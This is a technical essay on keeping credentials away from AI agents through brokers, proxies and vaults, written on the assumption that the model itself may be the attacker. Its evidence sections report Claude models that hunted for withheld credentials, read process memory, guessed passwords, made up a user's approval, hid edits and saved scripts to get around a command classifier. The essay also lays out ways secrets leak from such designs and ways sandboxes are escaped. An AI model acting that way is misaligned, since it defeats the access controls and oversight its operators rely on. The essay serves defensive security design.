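# Secret isolation for AI agents when the model itself is the adversary

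## How an agent can use a credential it never sees

Secret isolation is a family of designs that let an AI agent use a password, key or token without holding it. The agent makes a request that needs the secret, such as sending new code to a repository. Separate software that the agent can't access holds the secret and adds it to the outgoing request. Vendors call this software a proxy, vault, gateway or sidecar; the general name is broker. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Docker offer versions of it.

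Engineers built most of these designs against prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks a cooperative model into following instructions hidden in material it reads. A harder case is an adversarial model, which itself tries to obtain the secret, plans how to get it, and hides the attempt when that helps. How well secret isolation holds up against such a model depends on exactly what each design guarantees, and therefore on how the design works.

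### Agents, sandboxes and bearer tokens

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text it has to work from, including the user's request, its own earlier steps, file contents, and replies from other programs. It then writes the next step, often a command. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. The commands usually run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach.

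A credential is a password, key or token that makes a service accept a request. Many of the credentials that agents need are bearer tokens, strings of characters that anyone who holds them can use, as defined in *RFC 6750*, the internet standard on the subject (Jones and Hardt, 2012). The service does not check how the holder got the token.

Developers commonly give a program a token through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to the program and to every command the program starts. This is tolerable with ordinary software, because a programmer decided in advance what the software does with the value, but an agent writes its commands as it goes. The command that sends the token to GitHub needs the same permission to read the variable as the command that prints it on the screen. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a design for a broker, traces the whole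 problem to the agent's ability to both use and reveal the same credential. The agent can reveal a token without copying it word for word, since a model can transform or paraphrase it and pass it along in a tool call or a log entry. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that any command the agent runs in a cloud session can read the session's ordinary environment variables.

A credential can leak without an attacker. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace a key that a user pastes into a chat. Copies end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, mostly in systems designed to store and retrieve text. Infisical's vendor documentation, *Agent Proxy*, adds shell history and the model provider's transcripts to this list. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the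 Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell configuration file held 12 keys, including a GitHub token, and another agent kept all its stored credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read.

An attacker can easily steal a credential that an agent can read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Automated pipelines have the same weakness by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in one of the company's automated workflows normally shares a single trust domain, so a rogue agent there can access the authentication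 secrets.

### One request, step by step

For example, an agent might maintain one code repository on GitHub. It reads bug reports, edits files, runs tests, and pushes (uploads) its changes to a branch, a separate line of work that people can review before merging it into the main version. GitHub accepts a push only with a valid token, which the agent doesn't have but a broker outside the sandbox does.

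Claude Code's cloud sessions come close to this arrangement, and Anthropic documents them in enough detail to follow a push through.

1. The agent runs the push command in its sandbox. The git client there (git is the program that tracks versions of code) holds a stand-in credential meant for the broker, and sends the push to the broker.
2. The broker verifies the stand-in.
3. The broker compares the request with its rules. Anthropic's proxy refuses to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch. It answers API requests (requests from one program to another) about a repository outside the session with an error, and it rejects GitHub's GraphQL query interface altogether.
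4. If the request passes, the broker swaps the stand-in for the real token and sends the request on to GitHub.
5. GitHub treats it as an ordinary authenticated push and replies. The reply travels back to the git client, whose output joins the agent's context.

The agent still holds a credential in this design, but a much weaker one. Anyone who steals the stand-in gets only what the broker will do for its holder.

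Step 3 provides most of the protection against misuse, but its strictness varies considerably. An example sandbox policy from NVIDIA lets an agent read through the GitHub API but blocks writes. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, sends requests through a proxy. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, the proxy attaches a credential if an administrator has connected one for the destination host, forwards the request without a credential if the host is only on an allowed list, and blocks all other requests. *CapSeal* is the strictest of the three. Its broker checks a web request's method, host and path, then its size and headers, rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies, and compares the request body with a declared template.

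The rules also change over time. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) said that the git proxy checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. The current documentation says that the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, and refers users to GitHub's branch protection rules for that. If a repository owner relied on the older description, the token would stay secret, but the agent could overwrite the main branch.

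The reply in step 5 could expose the token to the model because it comes from the side that has the token. For example, a service might repeat the request's headers, including the token, in an error message. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a filter for this. When Docker's proxy has inserted a user-defined secret, it searches the reply for the secret, including some encoded forms, and masks any matches. Docker says the filter cannot guarantee that the secret stays hidden.

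### Three ways to build it

In the most common variant, the proxy replaces a placeholder with the real token when a request leaves the sandbox. The sandbox has an environment variable with the expected name, such as GITHUB_TOKEN, but its value is the placeholder, a meaningless string. Ordinary tools find the variable and start up normally. In OpenAI's GitHub example, printing the variable inside the sandbox shows only the placeholder. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini API can work the same way, with a dummy token that satisfies the GitHub command-line tool's local checks.

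This approach lets existing software run unchanged, but the agent composes the request that the proxy forwards, so an operator has to decide where the proxy may swap in the secret. OpenAI keeps one list of hosts the sandbox can contact and another of hosts that can receive the secret. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* also describes a setting that allows the swap in the request's headers, its body, or both. Anthropic calls headers alone the narrower setting, because agents often assemble the body from whatever content they are working on. The default is both.

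According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, the proxy must also decrypt each encrypted request, change it and encrypt it again, so the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate.

Swapping has two further limits. Some services require a signature computed from the secret instead of the secret itself, and a client in the sandbox would compute it from the placeholder and get it wrong. Other services exchange a long-lived secret for a session token. Anthropic's substitution works only on outbound traffic, so the session token enters the sandbox in a form the agent can read. Anthropic therefore tells developers to perform such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

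Another approach is to use the credential to fetch the resource before the agent starts. The operator names a repository and supplies a token when creating the session, and the platform copies the repository into the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the operator can replace the token during the session but can't change the list of repositories. If the agent only needs to read the code, the token isn't needed after the agent starts. Pushing changes requires authenticating again, so an agent that pushes still needs a broker for that step.

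In the third design, the agent describes the action it wants, and a broker outside the sandbox builds and sends the request. Anthropic's deployment guide sketches a git tool of this kind, which passes the agent's commands to a proxy that adds the authentication. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* applies the idea to whole workflows. The part that runs the agent has no write permissions, so it produces structured requests, such as opening an issue or adding a label, and separate jobs with their own permissions carry them out. GitHub notes that some configurations merge changes automatically, without human involvement.

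*CapSeal* is the most elaborate version. The agent registers a session, then requests permission for a particular kind of action. If the policy allows it, the broker issues a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. Each call carries a sequence number and a one-time value so that nobody can replay an old call. When the agent invokes the handle, the broker runs the checks and performs the action, and the system adds an entry to a tamper-evident log. For SSH, the standard way to run commands on a remote machine, the broker also fixes the host, the user and the form of the command, and caps the size of the output.

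The choice of design affects what an agent can do with an SSH key, even when the key stays secret. Docker's sandboxes can forward requests to an SSH agent on the user's machine, a small program that holds private keys and signs with them. Code in the sandbox can't read or copy a key, but it can ask for signatures. Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement for *CapSeal* because its safety depends on forwarding constraints that they considered hard to enforce. In their design, the broker runs the command instead. More generally, a broker that performs whole actions can limit the agent very narrowly, but somebody has to write a tool for each action, whereas a placeholder works with almost any web service immediately.

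### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents that work on long tasks, combines several of these variants. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) divides an agent into three parts. The session is the log of everything that has happened. The harness is the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. The sandbox is where the model's code runs.

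At first, all three shared a container with the credentials, so an attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens stored there to open new sessions without the original restrictions and delegate work to them.

Anthropic's engineers chose not to depend on narrow scoping, which means issuing a token that can do very little. Scoping, they write, "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and Claude keeps getting smarter. Whoever picks a scope has to guess what harm the holder could do with it, and that depends on how capable the holder is. For example, a capable agent with permission only to push a branch could do more than intended if it notices that a push triggers an automated build with wider rights. Scopes can also be too coarse. Anthropic's GitHub guide lists the same scope, `repo`,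 for copying a private repository and for creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes), so a token that allows reading also allows writing.

The engineers instead moved the tokens to where the sandbox cannot reach them. For git, the platform uses the repository's token to copy the code during sandbox setup and connects the local copy to GitHub, so the agent can push and pull without handling the token. For other tools, it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The model calls a tool through a dedicated proxy, which receives a token that identifies the session. The proxy then fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the service, so even the harness never has the credential. According to its current documentation, Anthropic's vault also offers the placeholder method for command-line tools and direct API calls.

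Git can store the token that connects the local copy to GitHub in the repository folder's settings, where an agent could read it as easily as an environment variable. The engineers state that the tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, which requires something outside the sandbox to add the token to each push, as the GitHub proxy does for Claude Code. The description "the agent never handles the token" doesn't establish that the token is unreachable, because an agent may be able to read a token it never uses.

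Moving the token out of the sandbox only partly answers the argument against scoping. It removes the assumption about what Claude could do with a token it holds, but not the one about what Claude could do through a proxy that uses the token on request. Scopes still matter for access through the proxy, and Anthropic still tells developers to give each GitHub token the minimum permissions.

### Four promises in one phrase

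Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. This is right if "leak" means that the credential is copied, and as long as the credential does stay out of the sandbox. But vendors usually tell customers that the agent never sees the secret, and a customer can interpret that as four different promises.

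One promise is that the model cannot read the secret. The secret's value appears nowhere the model can look, including its context, files, environment variables and replies from services. All the designs above aim for this, and it is what they do best. Kenney and colleagues argue that keeping reusable credentials out of the agent's view from the start eliminates most of the places where copies collect. Researchers have mostly tested this promise rather than the others.

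Preventing a model from reading a secret does not guarantee that the model cannot infer it. The time a service takes to respond, or the way a request fails, can carry information about the secret. Such an unintended signal is called a side channel. In *CapSeal*, Jin and colleagues exclude from scope side channels below the level of the events their broker handles, and product documentation rarely mentions side channels.

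Customers may also take the phrase to mean that the model cannot have the secret used beyond the permitted actions. Isolation does much less to ensure this. Maiti puts credentials in a proxy beside each agent and acknowledges that someone who takes over the agent gets the proxy's interface instead of the keys. Kenney and colleagues scored a set of threats before and after they added a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12 and a connection with excessive privileges only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because a broker doesn't reduce what a valid token can do at the service. Even perfect enforcement doesn't stop an agent from misusing the actions it is permitted to take. If the agent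 that maintains the repository uses its permission to push code to add a backdoor, the broker still adds the token because the stand-in is valid and the repository is the right one.

The last promise is that the owner can shut off access if the secret leaks or someone misuses the access it gives. Whether the owner can do this has little to do with where the token is stored. Anthropic periodically looks up vault credentials again during a session, so a replacement or deletion takes effect without a restart. At OpenAI, a replacement for a placeholder credential reaches only new sessions, and deleting a stored credential neither revokes the original token at the service that issued it nor stops a running session. The customer's own application has to do both. A stolen token is less useful if it expires quickly or works only with a private key held by the rightful user, but neither measure undoes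 a push that GitHub has already accepted.

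## How an adversarial model differs from an injected one

Vendors mostly make these four promises with prompt injection in mind. An injected agent is a cooperative model following instructions that an outsider planted. An adversarial model tries to get the secret as a goal of its own, without an outsider's instructions.

There is also a middle case, which we can call a task-driven model. It takes a credential only because the credential helps with its task. For example, a user might ask an agent to post a message on Slack without giving it a Slack token, and the agent might search the machine until it finds one.

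| | Injected agent | Task-driven model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | An outsider's text | The user's task | The model itself |
| Knowledge of the system | The outsider often has to guess | Whatever the task reveals | Whatever the task reveals, plus what the model looks up |
| Patience | Until the planted text leaves the context | Until the task is finished | No natural end |
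| Memory between runs | None, unless planted text gets into stored notes | Notes for later tasks | Notes for later attempts |
| Ability to find new flaws | Mostly flaws the outsider had in mind | Flaws that remove an obstacle | Any flaw within its skill |
| Access to people | Messages the outsider gets the agent to send | Ordinary contact with the user | Ordinary contact, which it can use to persuade |
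| Concealment | The outsider hides the planted text | Rare | Whenever it helps |

An injected agent can have the same skills as an adversarial model, and a careful outsider can tell it to explore, take notes and keep quiet. The practical differences come mostly from the attacker's position. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An adversarial model already works inside the system. It reads configuration files and error messages as part of its job, and a request that a broker refuses looks like an ordinary mistake.

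An adversarial model also has time. In security exercises that Anthropic later investigated, Claude models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in a single session. Models don't ordinarily remember earlier sessions, but operators increasingly give them ways to do so. For example, Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude write notes to files and learn across sessions. A near-final version of Fable 5.1 kept a workaround in a similar way. According to Anthropic, during an outage of the classifier that approves its commands, the model wrote a script that would get around future outages too. It saved the script as a skill, a file of instructions for later use.

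An agent can also use the people around it, since some of them can approve requests or hand over credentials. Fable 5.1 once made up a quote from the user to get past a check that required the user's approval. Concealment is much rarer in the published record. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview edited files without permission, then made sure the changes would not appear in the git history. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version.

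### When motive is irrelevant

Some guarantees should hold equally well against all three adversaries. The argument goes as follows.

1. A guarantee can cover every possible output of the agent. Whatever the agent writes, in whatever order, the thing the owner fears does not happen.
2. A model's motive affects the rest of the world only through its outputs.
3. So a guarantee that covers every output holds whatever the model wants.
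4. Broker designs make this kind of claim for some channels, the routes by which information passes between the agent and everything else.
5. For those channels, the guarantee carries over from the injected agent to the adversarial model.

Let *A* be the set of all output sequences the agent could produce, and let *r(a)* be everything the agent receives after producing the sequence *a*. The promise that the model cannot read a secret *s* means that *s* does not appear in *r(a)* for any *a* in *A*. An injected agent chooses from one part of *A* and an adversarial model from another, probably larger part. The promise covers both parts, so the owner doesn't need to know which adversary is present.

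With the placeholder design, a model can print the placeholder, encode it or send it to another address, but it still has only a meaningless string. Skill and persistence make no difference on this channel, so the owner doesn't need to work out the model's goals.

In *CapSeal*, Jin and colleagues explicitly allow for an agent that is "potentially malicious or compromised", and they require that it never obtain the secret or a functional equivalent, such as a reusable session token. They contrast this with older secret-management services, which also let a program use a key without exporting it but assume that the program is trustworthy.

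### Where the argument breaks

Each of these guarantees has a trusted base, meaning the software, hardware and people that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. In *CapSeal* this includes the broker, its policy engine, the secret store and the audit system. The operating system must also keep processes apart, and the attacker must not have root access (full administrative control of the machine). Jin and colleagues state these conditions and call their threat model conditional.

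The condition about root access assumes that the attacker can't take control of the machine. The guarantee therefore covers only outputs that don give the agent that control, rather than every output. How many outputs this excludes depends on the model's skill, so the guarantee still depends on the model's ability, though not on its motive. Anthropic's engineers saw the same weakness in narrow scoping.

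Earlier versions of Mythos Preview inspected the memory of running processes and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them. The credentials were for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API. A broker on the same machine as such a model would protect its secrets only if the operating system kept the model out of the broker's memory. A broker on a separate machine depends less on that isolation, but it still depends on the security of its machine and of the network connecting it to the model's machine.

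The argument also fails if the agent has a channel that nobody accounted for. An outside partner of Anthropic's tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, partly because the model didn't hide what it did and altered nothing outside the evaluation. But if the partner had relied only on a description of the sandbox, it would have been wrong about what the model could read.

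Other protections never covered every output. Docker's filter for replies, for example, can miss an encoded form of the secret that its designers did not anticipate, and an adversarial model has a reason to look for such an encoding.

Tests can also make a protection against typical attacks look like a protection against all attacks. Jin and colleagues tested *CapSeal* with scripts and fixed prompts. In the web-request tests, the two comparison systems, which give the secret directly to the agent, leaked the key in every trial, while *CapSeal* leaked it in none. This is good evidence that the broker removes the obvious leak. *CapSeal* also had no failures in the tests of unauthorized use, but neither did the comparison systems, so that result doesn't show that the broker prevented anything. An adversarial model would also search for new methods, which the scripts did not do.

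### A defence that trusts the planner

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. It gives a strong guarantee, but that guarantee does not carry over to a model that is itself the adversary. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program that determines which tools to call and how to pass data between them. A second model extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies security policies before tool calls.

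Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in an email. The planner writes a program that finds the address, fetches the notes and sends them. If an attacker has hidden instructions in the email, the planner never reads them. The second model, which extracts the address, does read them and may return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The interpreter can block the message if the policy doesn't allow sending the notes to an address from that source.

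This protects the planner from outsiders, but it doesn't stop a planner that is itself the adversary, because that planner can write the attack into the program from the start. For example, the planner could add a step that reads a credential file, even if it has never seen untrusted data.

Some of CaMeL's protection would remain if the planner were adversarial. A policy that forbids a tool altogether applies to any program, whoever wrote it. But policies that depend on the origin of a value would be weaker, because an address that the planner writes into the program can look like one the user supplied. An operator could put a broker behind CaMeL, and the broker's guarantee would still hold.

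CaMeL is designed to keep the plan safe whatever the untrusted data contains, whereas a broker is designed to keep the secret safe whatever the agent outputs. Only the broker's kind of guarantee makes the agent's motive irrelevant. A customer can test any product the same way by asking which part of the system could behave arbitrarily without breaking the product's guarantee.

### Repeated attempts

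A protection that nearly always works may be adequate against an attacker who gets a few tries. An adversarial model may get one in every run. If the protection fails with probability *p* in each run, it holds throughout *n* independent runs with probability (1−*p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1−*p*)^*n*.

If each run fails with probability *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% after 693 runs and reaches 95% after about 3,000. A company with many agents could do that many runs in a day. If *p* is exactly zero, the chance stays zero for any number of runs, so a guarantee that covers every output is worth much more than a low failure rate.

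Testing can hardly distinguish a true zero from a small probability of failure. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%. Jin and colleagues report a 95% interval for unauthorized use that runs from zero to 3.7%. If the true rate were 3.7%, an owner would have a 53% chance of at least one failure within 20 runs. An argument for a true zero therefore has to rest mainly on the design, with tests to check its assumptions.

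Prompt-injection tests show that repeated attempts can defeat a partial defence. Gray Swan, a security company, has an automated attacker that makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. A newer version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects tool-call results, the rate fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. These tests involve hijacking a cooperative model and don't measure credential theft, but repeated attempts at theft would also raise the chance of at least one success.

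### Independence and learning

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but they often are not. An older version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. If each attempt had independently had a 2.68% chance of success, the attacker would have broken nearly all of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each, but it broke 27. Some scenarios were much harder than others, so its successes were concentrated in the easier ones.

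The same thing happens when an owner is unsure whether a design has a flaw. Suppose a broker has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the model can find, and the model has a 0.1% chance of finding it in each run if it exists. The average chance per run is 0.001%, so treating 100,000 runs as independent gives a 63% chance of a loss. The correct answer is about 1%, because in the other 99% of cases there is nothing to find. For a design that claims a true zero, the owner should worry more about whether the assumptions are true than about the number of runs.

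The 1% is less comforting for a vendor, since all its customers share the flaw. Copies of a model also tend to try the same workarounds. After Fable 5.1 reached outside files through the compiler, the partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same on the same evaluation. An intermediate version of Opus 5 tried to get around a network restriction with a method similar to one Mythos Preview had used during training. Anthropic explains that the attempt failed because this sandbox did not have the same vulnerability.

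Learning makes repetition more dangerous than the formula suggests. If exactly one of 1,000 possible approaches works, a model that picks at random and forgets its failures has a 39% chance of succeeding within 500 runs and a 63% chance within 1,000. A model that records failed approaches and avoids them has a 50% chance within 500 runs and is certain to succeed within 1,000. In practice, a model can learn more than this from each failure, since an error message may rule out many approaches at once.

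A better attacker can also raise *p* without any change to the defence. Gray Swan trained the newer version of its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive because the attacker could practise on the scenarios and try many times. That caution is fair for outsiders, but an adversarial model that works in one repository every day is in much the same position as Gray Swan's attacker, which makes the test more realistic for this adversary.

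Detection helps the owner if somebody acts on it. Suppose each run succeeds with probability 0.1%, each failed run has a 1% chance of exposing the attempt, and the owner shuts the agent down after an exposure. The chance that the model ever succeeds is then about 9%, even with no other limit on the number of runs. If the chance of exposure is 10%, this falls to about 1%. Concealment therefore helps the model by giving it more attempts, even though it doesn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed.

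### Evidence from real models

Someone who runs agents today might object that deliberate adversaries are hypothetical, and developers' own assessments give this objection some support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with rating the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low".

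Behaviour also seems to be improving. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent models to act outside its boundaries. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags were not specific to credentials, and GPT-6 Astra still received some.

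However, a model that is neither injected nor deliberately adversarial can still take a credential. When versions of Mythos Preview lacked credentials for Slack or GitHub, they sometimes searched for them among the resources they could reach. These searches are one kind of attempt to circumvent restrictions, and Anthropic found such attempts of all kinds in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions (single responses). A rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 attempts in a million completions. The attempts Anthropic detected were never subtle and often failed. Some of the model's efforts to get credentials or extra permissions came after the surrounding software had explicitly warned it not to work around an obstacle.

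Later models behaved similarly. During an evaluation, an intermediate version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service. It guessed common passwords and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. In its review of the model's training, Anthropic also found cases where Opus 5 worked around a restriction to reach tools, credentials or information it was not supposed to have.

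The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives one explanation. Some training tasks opened with a login screen, supplied no suitable credentials, and rewarded the model for getting past the screen. Models learned to guess common passwords and, in more extreme cases, to create new API keys. Anthropic then built a test with login screens in environments that had not shown this problem. Every production Claude model it tested tried to get credentials in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious workarounds in about 20% of trials. Anthropic also audited its computer-use environments, flagged around half for rewarding or allowing such hacks, and temporarily removed those from future training.

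A model has no single value of *p*, because the rate of this behaviour depends on where it is measured. On a fixed set of older training environments, a classifier for clear misuse of credentials flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Across the full training mix, which included newer environments, the figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.43%, including attempts that the model abandoned. An owner who measures *p* on routine work may therefore learn little about what happens when the agent lacks a credential it needs.

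In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during misconfigured security exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to enter a security vendor's database. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have also reported incidents. The models in Anthropic's incidents had instructions to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards, so the behaviour is probably much less common in ordinary use.

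### What the evidence says about motive

None of these reports describes a model seeking secrets for their own sake. Anthropic is fairly confident that Mythos Preview was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

However, a model's motive is difficult to infer from what it writes. Anthropic initially reported in July that the models in three of the incidents appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when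 the evidence was unambiguous.

Evidence from models' internal activity doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reports that interpretability methods indicate that Mythos 5 is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. But a model can recognize that it is breaking a rule and still be trying only to finish the task.

Tests that find no hidden goals are also less reassuring than they seem, because an adversarial model would try to behave well while being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, internal evidence suggests that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. A 24-hour review before the model's internal release missed its most concerning behaviours, which emerged later when employees used it under monitoring. The review seems to have missed them because it did not recreate long, realistic runs,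 rather than because the model deceived the reviewers. Even so, a test that misses a model searching openly for credentials would probably also miss an adversarial model searching carefully.

The difference between the two motives affects what an owner should do. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked it. A broker that supplies the necessary access removes much of the reason for a task-driven model to search for the secret. An adversarial model would still try to get the secret even if every permitted request succeeded.

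During the same 24-hour review, testers pressed Mythos Preview to steal root cryptographic keys, which other keys depend on for their security, and it refused. The model would not commit an obviously harmful theft when asked, which is some evidence that it does not seek secrets indiscriminately. The refusal is much weaker evidence about whether it would take an ordinary GitHub token that nobody had mentioned and that would let it finish its work.

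## Whether the model can read the secret

Jin and colleagues call the first of the four promises non-disclosure. It holds if no output available to the agent contains the secret or anything that works in its place. Substitutes matter because a model could use one to gain access without the original token.

Let *s* be the secret, and let *E* be the set of values that give someone outside the broker some or all of the access that *s* gives. As before, *r(a)* is everything the agent receives after producing the outputs *a*. Non-disclosure means that for every possible *a*, no member of *E* appears in *r(a)*, whether plainly, encoded, or split across several replies. This definition doesn't cover what the agent could infer from response times or failed requests.

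The set *E* also includes the session tokens and cookies that many services issue in exchange for a long-lived secret. Some services return signed links, which let anyone who has the link fetch a file until the link expires. A service may also create a new key on request, which gives the agent a credential even if the original never leaves the broker. Placeholders and *CapSeal* handles are not in *E*, because only the broker accepts them.

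### Copies within the agent's reach

In the simplest leaks, the agent reads a copy of the secret from a place it can access, which takes no skill. GitHub lists the places that worried its engineers: environment variables, configuration files, SSH keys, workflow logs, and the /proc directory, where Linux shows details of running processes.

The most direct way for a model to read a secret is from its context. If the secret is in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the model receives it before running any commands. The security company Pluto Security examined Anthropic's Managed Agents from inside the sandbox and found that the agent could see system prompts, environment variables and mounted files, while credentials in the vault stayed outside the sandbox. The vault therefore does not hide a token from the model if the operator also pastes that token into the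 prompt.

Logs are a less obvious way for a secret to reach the model's context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found credential leaks in 520 of them. Of the 1,371 issues it attributed to developers' negligence rather than malice, 1,007 came from debugging messages that printed a credential. Agent frameworks copy a program's printed output into the model's context, so the model can read these messages even if the programmer thought they were private. With a placeholder design, the same message prints only the placeholder, so the credential doesn't leak even if nobody fixes the skill.

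The broker's own messages can still expose a secret, because the broker handles the real value. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each agent job in its own virtual machine and keeps the secrets outside it. In an early version, if an operator entered a secret in the wrong format, the error message could quote part of it. The message appeared outside the virtual machine, so the agent could see it only if someone copied it in, for example by pasting the error into a chat to ask for help.

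Process memory is harder to protect than printed output. On Linux, a program with enough permission can use /proc to read another process's environment variables, and sometimes its memory. So removing a token from the agent's own environment doesn't help if the agent can inspect another process that has it. Claude Mythos Preview obtained withheld credentials from process memory, as described above.

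Files are a different problem because an operator usually wants the agent to read most of them. GitHub gives its agents read-only access to the runner machine's whole file system and covers selected paths with empty folders. This avoids duplicating the machine's setup, but the agent can still read any credential in a place nobody thought to cover. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this mode also mounts the home directory, where many programs keep their credentials.

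Hiding files by name can also fail because a file can be reached by more than one name. Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many flaws in coding agents arise because a check approves a name and a later step acts on whatever object that name leads to. A rule that protects a file called .env must also cover every link to that file and, on a typical Mac, every capitalization of its name. Commey's broker, ZTAC, therefore finds the file first, applies the rules to it, and then checks that it is opening the same file. Ghosh's system also checks content. It leaves out files with typical credential names, then refuses to start if any remaining file contains the value of a secret that the operator has registered. This catches a secret copied to an unexpected place, but only if the secret is registered.

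On a cloud machine, an agent may be able to get credentials without finding a stored copy. Cloud providers run an identity service, often called a metadata service, at a fixed network address, and it issues temporary credentials to programs on the machine. An agent that can reach this address may get the same access as the machine, which can include the resources the vault was supposed to protect. Ghosh's proxy blocks these addresses even when an operator's list allows them. Pluto Security tried to reach one from inside Managed Agents and failed.

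### Why a credential needs a fixed destination

Even with every copy removed from the sandbox, the agent could read the secret if it could choose where the broker sends it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' logins to hardware, notes that secrets in vaults and proxies remain bearer tokens even though the model never sees them. Any server that receives a bearer token can use it or send it back, so the agent could pick one that returns the secret. Keeping the secret from the model therefore requires fixing the destination, which also limits how the agent uses the secret.

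A broker must attach the secret only to requests for an approved destination, and it must ensure that the server receiving the request is the one it checked. The second condition is harder because of the same gap between name and object that Commey describes for files. A host name can lead to a different address a moment after the check. A server can answer with a redirect, and the client may then repeat the request somewhere else. Two programs can also parse the same request as having different destinations.

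Ghosh's proxy deals with several of these problems. It looks up a host name once and connects to the address it checked. It requires the encrypted connection to name the same host, and it verifies the server's certificate. Each secret works only for exact host names, since a wildcard could include a subdomain that somebody else controls. For SSH, *CapSeal* compares the server's key with one recorded in the permission, so an impostor server with the right name fails the check.

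Automated testing found a serious flaw in Ghosh's proxy. The proxy checked one destination, but a server further along the route could have read a different destination from the same request and sent the real secret there. The system's records would have shown only the approved host. Ghosh has fixed the flaw, but a correct list of destinations is not enough if a proxy and the next server interpret a request differently.

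A host can also be too broad a destination. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running many coding agents on shared machines, gives the example of a GitHub token that works for GitHub's whole API. An agent could use it to copy private code to a public page on the same host, even though the token itself stays secret. *Aegis OS* therefore checks the path within the site as well as the host, as does *CapSeal*. A path restriction also helps non-disclosure directly, because it can block access to the parts of a service that issue new keys.

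Another reason to allow secrets only in headers is that many services store the body of a request and show it again later, as GitHub does with comments. A broker that inserts secrets into the body could therefore write a secret somewhere the agent is allowed to read. Ghosh's proxy inserts the secret into one named header and blocks the placeholder everywhere else in the traffic it reads.

### When the right service returns the secret

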